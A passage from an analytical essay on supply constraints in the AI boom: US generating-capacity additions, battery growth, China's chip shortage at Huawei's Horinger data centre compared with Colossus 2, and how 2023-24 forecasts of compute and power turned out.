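A planner who had relieved only the shortage of 2023 would have gained perhaps a year before hitting the next one. Denain and Rivière's count of robot parts has the same weakness, since it shows which part would run out first but not how long the second or third would last. AI planners might do better here than anywhere else in the boom. A good forecast of AI demand in early 2023 would have justified ordering transformers two years earlier, although a buyer would still have had to believe the forecast and pay for the transformers.

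### Power plants have yet to break a record from 2002

American developers added 58 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2002, a record at the time, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025). Gas plants made up 57 gigawatts of it. During the AI boom, developers added about 49 gigawatts in 2024 and 53 in 2025.

EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers plan to add 86 gigawatts in 2026. That would be a record, and 1.6 times the capacity added in 2025. But the U.S. fleet is about 50% larger than it was in 2002, the previous record year, so the planned additions equal about 7% of existing capacity, roughly the same share as in 2002.

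Developers have also missed their recent plans. They finished 77% of the 63 gigawatts they had planned for 2024, and 83% of the 64 gigawatts that, in the summer of 2025, they still expected to finish that year. Building was not much faster in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Developers added about 11.5 gigawatts of solar farms, compared with 12 a year earlier, and 8.2 gigawatts of batteries, up from 5.9 (2026 figures from Gearino 2026, *So Much Solar*). If they finish four-fifths of the 2026 plan, the total will be about 69 gigawatts, which would be a record and 1.3 times the 2025 total.

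Even if all 86 gigawatts were built, the plan would supply an average of around 19 gigawatts, about 4% of what the country uses, before subtracting the plants that close. That estimate applies typical average output for each type of capacity to Enerdata's breakdown of the plan: 43.4 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries, 11.8 of wind and 6.3 of gas. Batteries store power without generating any, and a solar farm averages about a quarter of its rated output.

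Batteries are the exception to the slow growth. Additions rose from about 10 gigawatts in 2024 to 15 in 2025, and 24 are planned for 2026, a growth rate of about 1.5-fold a year. Factories make batteries by the million, and a crew can install them in months. In the power industry, as in the war, output of standard products from a production line has grown much faster than output of large machines assembled one at a time.

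Until recently, AI used so little power that it could grow quickly without rapid growth in the whole grid. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the AI chips delivered by January 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts worldwide. That is less than 1% of American generating capacity. An industry that small can double several times by using spare capacity, especially if it pays for its own turbines. If its power needs kept doubling every year, they would reach 80 gigawatts within three years and exhaust the spare capacity.

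### China has the power but not the chips

China is short of AI computing capacity rather than power. Its National Energy Administration counted roughly 430 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times as much as the United States added. Yet one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

That site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built where villages once stood. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling towers and from Huawei's chip sales. It puts the total at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only 13% of Colossus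 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Time to first working chips | 20 months | under 8 months |
| Computing power in use | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million |
| Electrical capacity | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capacity per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

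(The dates, costs and power figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*; the last two rows are calculated from them.)

The build times are surprising because Chinese companies usually build factories much faster than American ones. Huawei may have had little reason to hurry, since it could not have filled the buildings any sooner. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In September 2026, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

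The main cause is American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, along with much of the equipment for making comparable ones. High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. A shortage of one type of part can therefore hold back a whole industry, even in a country with plenty of power, construction workers and state support. This counts against the argument that chips are too small a share of an automated economy's capital to slow it down.

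Epoch AI also expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. That would require Huawei's supply to grow about 2.6 times as fast as Nvidia's each year, which would be catch-up growth from a very small base. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is planning a site of about a gigawatt in Inner Mongolia that could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt would run fewer than half as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2 already has.

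### What forecasters expected in 2023 and 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest of the well-known forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), where he extended the recent trend to predict that the largest AI cluster would grow tenfold every two years. In December 2023, Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, forecast the market for AI chips. The IEA's *Electricity 2024* projected electricity use, and the EIA surveyed power developers about their plans.

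| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: largest AI cluster in 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 1.1 million, 946 MW |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment in 2026 | about $500 billion | over $700 billion planned by four companies |
| Su: AI chip market in 2027 | $400 billion | Nvidia alone at a rate of about $250 billion by January 2026 |
| EIA survey: US generating capacity added in 2024 | 63 GW | 49 GW |
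| IEA: electricity for data centers and cryptocurrency in 2026 | just over 800 TWh | probably nearer 650 TWh |

Forecasts of chips and money were accurate or too low, while forecasts of power were too high. The investment comparison slightly overstates the AI boom, because not all of the four companies' spending is for AI. The IEA outcome in the table is a rough estimate. It takes the agency's later figure of 415 terawatt-hours for data centers in 2024, then adds two years of growth at the earlier rate and an allowance for cryptocurrency. Part of the IEA forecast's error probably comes from a starting figure that was too high.

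Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast was remarkably good, though most people thought it absurd when he made it. The growth trend in cluster power held from 10 megawatts to a gigawatt, but the power supply is now starting to limit it. The forecast's next step, a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts in 2028, looks much less likely, because the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, is due to reach only about 2.3 gigawatts that spring. Epoch AI's own 2025 projection of a 9-gigawatt supercomputer in 2030 is still possible if power keeps doubling every year after that.

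### Could heavy industry have gone faster?

The boom may show that production can grow at wartime rates without a war. Companies multiplied AI computing capacity by 2.5 each year, from a large base, through ordinary contracts and high prices. This weakens the argument that robot production could grow as fast as fighter production did only if a government took control of industry. The evidence applies best to products that can draw on a much larger industry, as AI chips drew on memory and chip factories. Robots could draw on car plants in a similar way.

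The less encouraging reading is that the boom did not speed up the heavy industries that everything else depends on. American electricity generation grew about 3% in 2024. In Binder's model of an automated economy, electricity doubles in 4.3 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Some of the richest companies in history wanted more power and still could not buy turbines or transformers for quick delivery.

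Which reading matters more for AI-directed growth depends on whether heavy-equipment makers were unable to expand faster or unwilling to. There is good evidence that they were unwilling. The industry delivered the turbines for 57 gigawatts of American gas plants in 2002, nine times the gas capacity planned for 2026. Orders then collapsed, and manufacturers spent years closing factories and cutting jobs. They have been wary of another bubble ever since. Turbine orders also surged only in 2024 and 2025, which left little time to build new factories before 2026.

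AI managers would not remove that fear, because customers could still stop ordering however well production was scheduled. Large advance payments or government guarantees might remove it. Without them, the manufacturers have chosen to expand slowly. In December 2025, GE Vernova planned to raise its output from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028. At that pace, output would take more than seven years to double, compared with ten months for the horsepower of American wartime aircraft.
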